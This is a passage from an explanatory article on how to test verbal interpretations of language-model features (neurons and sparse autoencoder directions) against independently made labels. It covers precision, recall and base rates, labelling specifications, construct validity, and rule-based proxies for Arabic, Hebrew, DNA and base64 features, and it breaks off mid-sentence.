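# Independent ground truth for testing interpretations of learned model features

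## Features, interpretations and why outside labels are needed

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network. In much of this work, a researcher picks one internal unit, looks at the inputs on which it takes high values, and briefly describes what it seems to respond to, such as text in Arabic script or song titles. This description is an interpretation, and it may be wrong. Testing it requires labels that mark where the described concept is present and where it is absent, and these labels must be made without looking at the unit's values.

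### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Some of these numbers are the activations of neurons, the network's hidden units, and each neuron has one activation per token. Developers choose the training procedure but don't assign meanings to neurons, so someone has to work out after training what, if anything, each neuron means.

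Many neurons seem to stand for more than one thing, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example, from the image network Inception v1, is a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

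The usual explanation has been the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Directions that outnumber the neurons cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere, but the interference does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. A single neuron is then part of many directions and fires for all the concepts they represent.

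Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

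A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the separate directions. It is a second network, which takes the list of activations **x** at one token and rewrites it as a sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(**x**) is how much of that direction is present. The SAE computes each fᵢ as a weighted sum of the entries of **x** plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the total size of the fᵢ. The second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero at any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions on their 512 neurons, and looked most closely at a run with 4,096.

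From here on, "feature" means any internal unit with one number per input position, whether a neuron, a direction or one of the fᵢ of an SAE. A feature fires at a position when its number there exceeds a stated threshold, which is often zero for an SAE. A feature need not correspond to a meaningful concept. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes an SAE feature as "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept", and the same is true of a neuron.

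Researchers again disagree about whether SAEs are necessary at all. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, thought it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejected superposition as the explanation of the classic polysemantic neurons. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative values of a neuron, taken separately) in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, but acknowledged that the figure depends on how weak activations are treated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a late November reply to Cammarata, *LLMs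 are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token for their predictions to stay nearly unchanged. The share falls as models grow, but the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Whichever units researchers choose to study, they still describe each one in words and need to check whether the description is true.

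### Reading the top of the list

To interpret a feature, a researcher usually starts by running a large body of text through the model, sorting the inputs by how strongly they activate the feature, reading the top ten or twenty, and naming what they have in common. Increasingly, a language model does the reading and naming. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the result is a hypothesis, and criticize the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions.

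Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how badly the procedure can go wrong. They examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as the announcement of a football stadium or a wartime air battle. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have supported a confident interpretation of the neuron.

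Neuron 221 was not an exception. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a list or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent of the sets for random directions and 14 percent of the random draws. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of the model. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern changes with the dataset. A shared theme among the top ten sentences is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the feature responds to that theme.

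Even with a broad dataset, the method leaves out most of what a feature does, including its weak activations. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic script feature and found Arabic script in 98 percent of its strongest activations but only 25 percent of its weakest.

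There is still some reason to focus on strong firings. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero on every pass through a model, which raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. If the model depends mainly on strong firings, an interpretation that covers only those may be worth having. But such an interpretation is a claim only about strong firings, and the wording "this feature responds to the *Titanic*" does not make that clear.

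More seriously, a list of the inputs that activate a feature cannot include inputs that should have activated it but did not. Suppose every text at the top of the list is a harmful request. The feature may activate on all harmful requests or on only a small, arbitrary subset of them, and the list would look the same. This difference matters to anyone who plans to use the feature to detect harmful requests, because in the second case it would miss most of them.

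In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each feature of a large SAE, they collected fifteen activating texts, had a language model write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored 0.9 or more on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79 percent of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for the real examples themselves. So about 6 percent of the features that seemed well understood fail to fire on at least half of the texts that should activate them. This figure may make SAEs look better than they are, because Tian and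 colleagues had first discarded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, including any too rare to supply fifteen examples.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* points out that some rare features may encode a particular wording or piece of syntax, which a paraphrase removes. Such a feature is working correctly when it stays silent on the paraphrase, and its interpretation is too broad.

### Two lists over the same inputs

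A comparison of two complete lists can supply what the top of the list cannot. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the general form. For a fixed set of inputs, one list records the feature's activation at each position, and the other records a label for whether the concept is present there. The positions may be whole texts, single tokens or the pixels of an image, and the labels may come from human raters, an annotated dataset, a rule or another model. The interpretation's score is some function of the two lists. Oikarinen and colleagues fitted evaluations from 19 earlier studies into this scheme, although the studies seemed to have little in common.

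In the simplest version, both lists contain only 1s and 0s. The feature's list has a 1 wherever the feature fires, and the concept's list has a 1 wherever the concept is present. Three quantities describe how the two lists relate.

- **Precision** is the share of the positions where the feature fires at which the concept is present.
- **Recall** is the share of the positions where the concept is present at which the feature fires.
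- **Base rate** is the share of all positions at which the concept is present.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the first two with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the first three. The right interpretation is "pet". Here is how it compares with three alternatives.

| Interpretation | Pictures with the label | Base rate | Precision | Recall |
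|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

"Dog" is too narrow, and its precision suffers because the neuron also fires on a cat. "Animal" has perfect precision, since every input that makes the neuron fire is an animal. Only its recall shows that it is too broad, because the neuron doesn't fire on half of the animals. Perhaps the most common way to check an interpretation is to show people the top activating inputs and ask whether the description fits. This measures only precision, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

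That perfect precision means little because the base rate of "animal" in this collection is 1. A feature that fired at random would have, on average, a precision equal to the base rate, so even a random feature would have perfect precision here, and no feature could have less. The same precision would be impressive in ordinary text, where most concepts are rare.

The base rate also links precision and recall. Precision multiplied by the share of positions where the feature fires equals recall multiplied by the base rate, because both products give the share of positions where the feature fires and the concept is present. For example, if a concept is present at 1,000 of a million tokens and a feature fires at 500 tokens with a precision of 0.9, the feature catches 450 of the 1,000 cases, so its recall is 0.45. Checking all 500 firings perfectly would not be enough to calculate recall without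 an estimate of how common the concept is, and that estimate also requires labels on positions where the feature doesn't fire.

Terminology for these quantities varies between papers. Bricken and colleagues write "specificity" for precision and "sensitivity" for recall. In medical statistics, specificity instead means the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. Tian and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the share of newly written, similar texts that activate a feature, with no named concept involved. Oikarinen and colleagues swap precision and recall, so their "recall" for "animal" is 1 and their "precision" is 0.5. They treat the activations as the truth and the concept as a prediction of them, and they admit that this choice is arbitrary. This report treats the feature as a detector and the labels as the truth, so a false alarm lowers precision and a miss lowers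 recall, whatever words a given source uses.

### What "ground truth" means, and what labels leave open

Machine learning researchers call the reference answers against which they score a prediction the "ground truth", but these answers can be wrong. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for DNA sequences, which they checked with a computed score for runs of the letters A, T, C and G. The score missed real sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing bases, and the feature fired on some of these. Official labels can also be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite a single SAE feature that was more accurate than the labels of CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Labels are still a useful standard because their errors have a different origin from those of the feature. When the labels and the feature agree, the agreement is unlikely to come from a shared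 mistake, and when they disagree, someone can look at the input and judge which is wrong.

Even close agreement shows only that the feature tracks the concept, not that the model uses the feature. An SAE learns from activations alone, and Bricken and colleagues note that its features could reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in how the network works. Finding out requires intervening on the model. Bricken and colleagues use ablation, in which they run the model up to the layer in question, break the activations into features, subtract the one under study, run the rest of the model, and see which predictions get worse. However, switching off part of a network can put the rest into a state that never occurred in training, and this alone can produce odd behavior.

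A feature's effect on the output can differ considerably from what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output toward the token "John", both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Even if labels based on that description matched the neuron's firings at every position, the description would still omit the neuron's effect on "John".

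## Stating an interpretation so that labels can test it

A short phrase can stand for several claims. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated descriptions of features, has two descriptions of the same feature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each written by a different language model. One is "John". According to the other, the feature fires on "John" and close variants such as "Johnson" when they appear in a list of proper names. Someone who had seen only a few examples could accept both descriptions, but they lead to different predictions about most text.

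| Text | "John" | "John" and variants, in a list of names |
|---|---|---|
| "John" in a list of names | fires | fires |
| "John" in an ordinary sentence | does fire | does not fire |
| "Johnson" in a list of names | does not fire | fires |
| "Johnson" in an ordinary sentence | does not fire | does not fire |

The longer description has three clauses, which cover the name, its variants and the list. Each clause needs its own labels, because a single score for the whole description doesn't show which part is wrong. Suppose the feature fires on every "John" and on nothing else, and three in ten of the Johns in the sample are in lists. Its precision is only 0.3 against the whole description but 1 against "John" alone, so removing the last two clauses would correct the description. Researchers who study protein models already test clauses separately.

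Clauses about context deserve particular suspicion. Neuronpedia describes a feature of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, as "references to a specific person named "Johnson" in scientific and political contexts". The feature may fire only in those contexts, or the explainer's examples may just happen to come from them. Testing the feature on sports reports that mention a Johnson would show which. The clause "a specific person" is harder to label because it could mean one particular Johnson or anyone with that name, and someone has to decide which before labelling starts.

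### What a phrase leaves open

The first decision is which unit carries a label. It may be a token, a word or a whole passage in text, a pixel or the whole picture in an image, and an amino acid in a protein. This choice can change a score a lot. Suppose a model splits "14 March 1879" into four tokens and a feature fires only on "March". Recall on this date is 0.25 if all four tokens count as positive, but 1 if the date counts as one unit.

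Most language models also process text from left to right. At "14" the model has not yet processed "March", so the feature's activation there can't depend on it, though an annotator who sees the whole sentence will mark "14" as part of a date. The opposite mistake also happens. Cammarata found that the *Titanic* neuron's seemingly unrelated functions were often a matter of detecting that "boat" comes next. The automated tool had missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

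The claim should also specify which forms it covers, such as languages, genres and spellings. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, that fires for the color yellow and also for images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". If the labels are based on pixel color, the neuron's response to a picture of the word "banana" in black ink would count as a false alarm. It is an error only if the claim was about the color yellow rather than the idea of yellow.

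Testing a claim also requires near misses, inputs that resemble the concept but lack it. If the labelled sample contains dates and ordinary sentences but no other numbers, the interpretations "dates" and "numbers" will score equally well. Random text contains few near misses for most concepts, which matters when interpreting a result from Tigges and colleagues. Their judge model used descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.

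Finally, the interpretation needs a threshold for when the feature counts as firing. One convention sets the threshold at a percentile of the feature's own values, and another sets it at a fraction of the feature's highest value. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their values are above the 97th percentile or, for negative values, below the 3rd. A percentile threshold fixes in advance how often the feature fires, which can cap its precision. A feature with a threshold at the 97th percentile fires on 3 percent of tokens. If the concept is present at only 0.1 percent of tokens, even a feature that catches every case has a precision of 0.001 / 0.03, or about 0.03. A fraction of the highest value avoids this problem but depends heavily on one extreme token. Cammarata is somewhat against standardizing the threshold across neurons, which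 is reasonable as long as each claim includes its own.

Researchers must also decide how to treat activations below the threshold. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. "Trump" may be correct for the strong activations and "things associated with Trump" for the weak ones, but each claim needs its own set of labels. Researchers can also leave out the weak activations if they state that the claim covers only the strong ones.

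### From "fires on dates" to a specification

A labelling specification writes these decisions down before anyone compares the labels with the feature. Here is an invented one for a feature F, whose original description was "fires on dates":

> F fires on calendar dates in English prose. A calendar date gives a day and a month, with the month in letters and with or without a year, as in "14 March 1879" or "March 14th". Dates used as names, such as "the Fourth of July", also count. Each token is labeled separately. Tokens are positive from the one that completes the day and month to the end of the date, and the date's earlier tokens are unscored. Dates written wholly in numerals are also unscored and are tested as a separate claim. All other tokens are negative, including lone years, weekdays, and months without a day. The sample must contain at least 200 near misses, such as fractions, Bible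 verses, version numbers, and "march" or "may" as a verb beside a number. F counts as firing when its activation exceeds a fifth of its highest value on a separate sample of a million tokens. The claim does not cover weaker activations. It fails if precision is below 0.9 or recall is below 0.8.

Most of these choices could have been different. The two cutoffs at the end are arbitrary, and a researcher who wants to use F to redact dates from medical records would need a much higher recall. The interpretation is testable because two people could use it to label the same text and mostly agree, and because some results would count against it. For example, if F also fires whenever a month appears without a day, precision will fall and "months" becomes a candidate interpretation. That new claim needs a fresh sample, because the old one suggested it.

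### What makes a unit fire and what it adds

This specification covers only the inputs that make F fire. Any claim about how F affects the model's output is separate. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by an activation that varies with the input, to the running list of numbers that the layers update.

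The automated description of the "John" neuron covers the activation but not what the vector adds. The activation's sign also matters, because neurons in this model have a gate that, when shut, holds the activation close to zero. According to Shone and Dunlap, the gate of the "John" neuron is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its vector. Someone who read the vector without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron pushes the model away from "John", and collecting the inputs with the highest positive activations would only find cases where the gate is shut.

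A specification for a neuron should state which activation sign it covers. A claim about the neuron's effect on the output needs a different test from a claim about when it fires. Labels can mark the positions where the next word is "John", and a researcher can check whether the neuron fires there, but this tests only a claim about firing. To show that the neuron makes the model more likely to predict "John", the researcher has to ablate it.

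### Which concept to test

A specification can be precise and still name the wrong concept. A well-known disputed case is unit 55 of layer 4e in Inception v1, a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) said that mysterious neurons usually turn out to have a simple explanation, but treated polysemantic neurons as the exception. Cammarata now thinks that calling this neuron polysemantic was a misreading, and that it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

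Gao (高, 2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the original reading relied on feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it excites the neuron as much as possible. The network's training images included many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked for the images that inhibit the neuron most. Pointed fox faces, flames and water jets from fireboats excited the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibited it.

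The evidence from inhibition is weaker than the evidence from excitation. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out that Inception v1 sets negative values to zero before passing them on, so later layers cannot distinguish a strongly inhibiting image from a slightly inhibiting one. In the later layers of this network, the most inhibiting images also often have no visible relation to the most exciting ones. An opposition between V shapes and round shapes may still help explain how the neuron computes its value, but differences among the inhibiting round shapes don't reach the rest of the network.

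The foxes and flames matter more, because they are neither cats nor cars. An older explainer, AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, proposed this kind of test. If such a neuron represented "sleekness", it should also fire for snakes and ferrets. The explainer reports that researchers had tried this on similar neurons and found that they fired only for cats and cars. If the new examples hold up, they contradict that finding for this neuron. They do not yet establish that it represents "V shape", since they may be the examples that suggested that interpretation.

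The worry about such rereadings is that a broad enough concept can make any interpretation fit. For example, nearly every photograph contains a V somewhere, in a collar, a roof or the fork of a branch. Cammarata's general theory, recursive generalization, adds to this worry. According to the theory, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training continues, so one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Gao illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, then round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Each step is plausible, but a series of such steps could connect almost any two things.

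New inputs can show whether a shared concept is real or was invented to save the interpretation. "V shape" and "cat face or car front" fit the original examples equally well, but they give different labels to open scissors, geese in formation, a cat in profile and the rounded front of an old Volkswagen. A researcher should fix the size and orientation of the V, choose such images before running the network, and measure recall as well as precision. If the concept is too broad, the neuron will not respond to most of the images that fit it. A list that grows to cover each new example, such as "cat face, car front, fox or flame", is too narrow, because it fits the images seen so far without predicting anything about the next one. For recursive generalization, copies of the network saved during training can also show whether "diy" came between "iy" and "do it yourself".

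Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain areas that seem to prefer faces or bodies but also respond to some objects. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues propose a way to show which visual features such an object may share with the preferred category (*Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*). A method like this yields a candidate for the shared concept, which then needs testing on other images.

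Tigges and colleagues say that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* gives the example of the English word "gate", which would seem to have several meanings to people who have separate words for a pedestrian gate and a vehicle gate. Sometimes the observer lacks the concept. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Its value rises with warmth and also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

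Some groupings may still be better than others. Tigges and colleagues trace how earlier neurons drive a neuron and how later ones use it, and still find some neurons genuinely polysemantic. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that a model's representations may have a fixed set of basic concepts. Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". That word is enough until the person needs to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. They prove that, if every representation is a sum of a few features from a sufficiently rich set, any smaller vocabulary that describes the representations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features.

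The assumption may be false, but it has testable consequences. When SAEs of six sizes were trained on two models that turn text into vectors, about 70 percent of the features in the smallest, which had roughly 4,000 directions, had matches at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. These matches are evidence that some units are stable, but not that anyone has named them correctly. The largest SAEs also recovered both broad and narrow concepts in geography and the classification of species, so a researcher who thinks a feature stands for France should also test "Europe".

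### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the term construct validity for cases where a test is supposed to measure a quality, such as anxiety, that no available criterion fully captures. Researchers then judge the test by checking predictions that follow from interpreting its scores as a measure of that quality.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation holds whatever the test measures. Someone might interpret the test as a measure of proneness to anxiety, but it might measure academic ambition instead. Further predictions help distinguish the two interpretations. The scores also rise with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, which fits anxiety, and have almost no relation to social class or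 vocational aims, which counts against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that relate a quality to other qualities and to observations. A feature's precision against one set of labels is like the correlation with sweat. It becomes evidence for a concept when other predictions from that concept also succeed and the predictions of rival concepts fail.

Cronbach and Meehl also faced a problem much like the cat-and-car one. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on a scale for psychopathic personality, and so did professional actors. "Disposition to violate society's rules" would cover the hunters but not the actors, and a definition wide enough for both would be hard to write. They nevertheless defended the scale, because clinicians who knew it could guess such results beforehand. By that standard, an interpretation may cover an odd assortment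 of inputs if someone who holds it can say in advance which other inputs belong. But Cronbach and Meehl added that repeated failures show that the concept is "too loosely defined to yield verifiable inferences".

Researchers first need to agree on the definition of what they are testing for. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists test their measures against a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

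## Labels computed by rule: likelihood ratios, character sets and regular expressions

Once a researcher has defined a concept, the easiest way to label text is to write a program that applies the definition. A program can label tens of millions of tokens, which helps when the concept is rare, and it applies the same rule to every token. It also doesn't need the feature's activations. However, the definition must be computable, so researchers usually have to use a proxy that mostly matches the concept but sometimes differs from it.

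Bricken and colleagues published the formulas for the proxies they used on four features of their one-layer model. The features respond to Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data (such as email attachments) with 64 ordinary characters.

### A likelihood ratio as a label

Each proxy scores a piece of text s by comparing two probabilities:

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

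Here P(s | context) is the probability of s in text of the relevant kind, such as DNA, and P(s) is its probability in the training data overall. With natural logarithms, a score of 7 means s is about 1,100 times as likely in DNA as in the training data overall.

Bricken and colleagues estimate P(s) by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in s, treating the tokens as independent. For DNA and base64, they estimate P(s | context) by treating s as a string of random characters. The DNA letters A, T, C and G each have probability 1/4, and the 64 permitted base64 characters each have probability 1/64. Any other character in a base64 string has probability 10⁻¹⁰, so a stray character greatly lowers the score but doesn't make it minus infinity, as a probability of zero would.

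The three strings below are scored as DNA, using the same value of 10⁻¹⁰ for characters outside the DNA alphabet and an invented frequency of 10⁻⁵ for every token.

| Text | Tokens | P(s given DNA) | P(s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATTACA | 2 | (1/4)⁷ ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | +13.3 |
| CAT | 1 | (1/4)³ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | +7.4 |
| TGG AGT | 2 | (1/4)⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | −8.3 |

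"CAT" gets a high score although it also appears in ordinary text, as in "CAT scan", so Bricken and colleagues always score groups of at least two tokens when they look for DNA. This reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. For example, the film title *Gattaca* would score +13.3 if written in capitals.

"TGG AGT" is real DNA, but it gets a low score because it contains a space. Each three-letter token adds 7.4, and each forbidden character, such as a space, subtracts 23.0. A long run of DNA can still score above zero with one space in it. For example, four such tokens with a single space among them score +6.4. But a sequence written entirely in spaced triplets, as biologists often write genes, never reaches a positive score, because each new triplet adds another space.

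The score also depends on where the scored text begins. In "The primer was GATTACA", the last two tokens score +13.3, but the whole sentence scores far below zero because of its spaces and other letters. A feature's activation at a token can depend on the tokens before it. The Arabic feature, for example, might fire more strongly toward the end of a long Arabic string. The proxy for a token is therefore the highest score of any stretch of text that ends at that token.

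Scripts need no model of random characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, puts Arabic, Hebrew and some other scripts in blocks of their own, so a program can simply look up where a character belongs. Bricken and colleagues turn this into a likelihood with Bayes' rule:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)

By Bayes' rule, the score log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ) for a string s equals log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ). P(Arabic | s) is set to 1 if every character in s is in an Arabic Unicode block and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. P(Arabic) is estimated by applying the same check to a random sample of the data. If P(Arabic) is 0.0013, text wholly in Arabic script scores +6.6 and all other text scores −16.4.

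The tokenizer often splits a non-Latin character into two tokens, each a fragment with no script of its own. For a single fragment, Bricken and colleagues sample its occurrences and use the share that belong to the script. Taken literally, this method can label Hebrew text as Arabic, because the proxy takes the higher of the scores for the fragment and the full character. The Hebrew letter ע and the Arabic letter آ end in the same byte. If a tenth of that byte's occurrences were Arabic, the byte alone would score +4.3, while the full Hebrew letter would score −16.4.

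The proxy uses logarithms because of how a language model makes predictions. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and exponentiates the logits to get probabilities. Features in this model add to the logits roughly in proportion to their activations, so adding a fixed amount of activation multiplies the odds of a token by a fixed factor. Bricken and colleagues had the intuition that training would therefore push features to track log-likelihoods, though they offer no derivation. Even if they were right, the proxy would be only a rough measure of log-likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the true ratio can never exceed 1/P(context). If one token in 100,000 were DNA, the log of the true ratio could be at most 11.5, but the proxy gives "GATTACA" a higher score. The error comes from the estimate of P(s), which does not account for DNA usually appearing next to more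 DNA.

Bricken and colleagues use only the sign of the DNA score to label text. Zero is in principle a generous cutoff, because text that scores just above it is only slightly more likely to be DNA than text picked at random. But the exact values hardly matter for labelling, because the scores fall into two well-separated groups, with few strings near zero.

### Four features and their proxies

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. The share rises to 98 percent among activations above 5. Among the weakest activations it is 25 percent, which is still nearly 200 times the base rate.

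Recall is lower than precision. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy's yes-or-no labels. When a concept is rare, the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels is close to the square root of precision times recall. With a precision of 0.81, this formula gives a recall of about 0.68, which is only a rough estimate because the feature's activations are graded.

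Bricken and colleagues found that other features fired on some of the tokens the Arabic feature missed. In their random examples, the feature did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, the main feature usually fires only on the last token, and a different feature fires on the first. A search for Arabic text that used only the main feature would miss these tokens, even though the SAE as a whole represents them as Arabic. These misses therefore reflect how the SAE splits the concept across features, much as in feature absorption, which researchers have studied with labels as simple as a word's first letter.

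The Hebrew feature has a correlation of 0.55 with its proxy, and part of the shortfall may have the same cause. A companion feature fires on the byte that begins most Hebrew characters and predicts the byte that completes them. Errors in the labels also lower the correlation. Some of the main feature's strong activations fall on spaces and punctuation, which many scripts share. These characters belong to other Unicode blocks, so the proxy marks a space between two Hebrew words as not Hebrew. Giving shared characters the label of the text before them would probably fix most of these cases.

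For DNA the correlation is 0.8, and most of the disagreement is due to the proxy. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples in which the feature and the proxy disagreed, and in all but two the feature indicated a DNA sequence. In "5'-TCT", the feature fires on the punctuation before the letters, which isn't DNA but signals that DNA follows. Firing there is useful, because the model predicted the following letters less well when they switched the feature off. A specification of "DNA or an immediate cue that DNA follows" would count these firings as correct. The feature also tends to miss the first few tokens of a sequence, when there is little evidence that the text is DNA.

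The base64 feature has the lowest correlation, at 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mostly to a proxy that is too broad. The proxy compares a string only with text in general, so it can't separate base64 from similar contexts such as hexadecimal, which programmers use for colors and memory addresses. Hexadecimal strings contain only digits and the letters A to F, all of which base64 permits. With the invented token frequencies from before, "9F3A" as two tokens scores +6.4 as base64, because it looks so unlike ordinary text. The SAE has a separate feature for hexadecimal. A model of hexadecimal with probability 1/16 per character would give the same string +11.9, so a program that chose the higher-scoring model would label it correctly.

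Companion features matter here too. When the SAE has 512 directions, a single feature seems to cover all base64 text. With 4,096 directions there are three, and the one under test fires more on letters. Another fires more on single digits because of how the tokenizer works. The tokenizer joins two adjacent digits into one token, so a lone digit in base64 means that the next token does not begin with a digit. The digit feature therefore gives less support to digits as the next token.

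Bricken and colleagues could not explain the remaining feature until they noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They guessed that it fires on base64 that encodes readable text. To check, they used a program to decode substrings of each feature's top examples and keep those that yielded the most printable characters. Of the three features, only this one had top examples that contained readable text. No one could have labelled these strings by eye, but comparing top examples does not show how often the feature misses encoded text.

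The four correlations don't reliably rank the features, because a low value can come from a bad feature, a bad proxy or a concept that the SAE has divided among several features. Finding the cause in each case required looking at individual examples where the feature and the proxy disagreed. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the four features for being easy to analyze, so their results show that some features closely match a simple concept, but not how common such features are.

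### Regular expressions, token tests and parsers

Many rules give a yes or no directly. A regular expression describes a pattern of characters for a program to find. For the calendar dates in the earlier specification, one could start with this:

`\b\d{1,2} (January|February|…|December)\b`

A simple regular expression for dates matches one or two digits, a space and the name of a month. It finds "14 March" but not "March 14th" or "the Fourth of July", which need their own patterns, and it wrongly matches "12 April" in the address "12 April Lane". Excluding street names would make the label on "April" depend on "Lane", which the model has not yet processed when it reaches "April".

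Regular expressions match characters, while features have one value per token, so someone has to write code that converts the matches into token labels. Tokens don't always begin where words do (the token for "March" often includes the space before it). An error that shifts every label by one token could make a perfect feature look worthless.

Deliberately shifting the labels by one token can reveal neurons that appear to match nothing under the original labels. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in several GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. They inspected many of these neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests. Some tests used labels based on the token itself, such as whether it is all in capitals or contains a digit. One neuron fired when the *previous*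 token contained a comma, so they reran their tests for individual tokens with every label shifted one token later. This turned up many more neurons of the same kind, most often in layers 4 to 6.

Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation v disappears once the label y is known:

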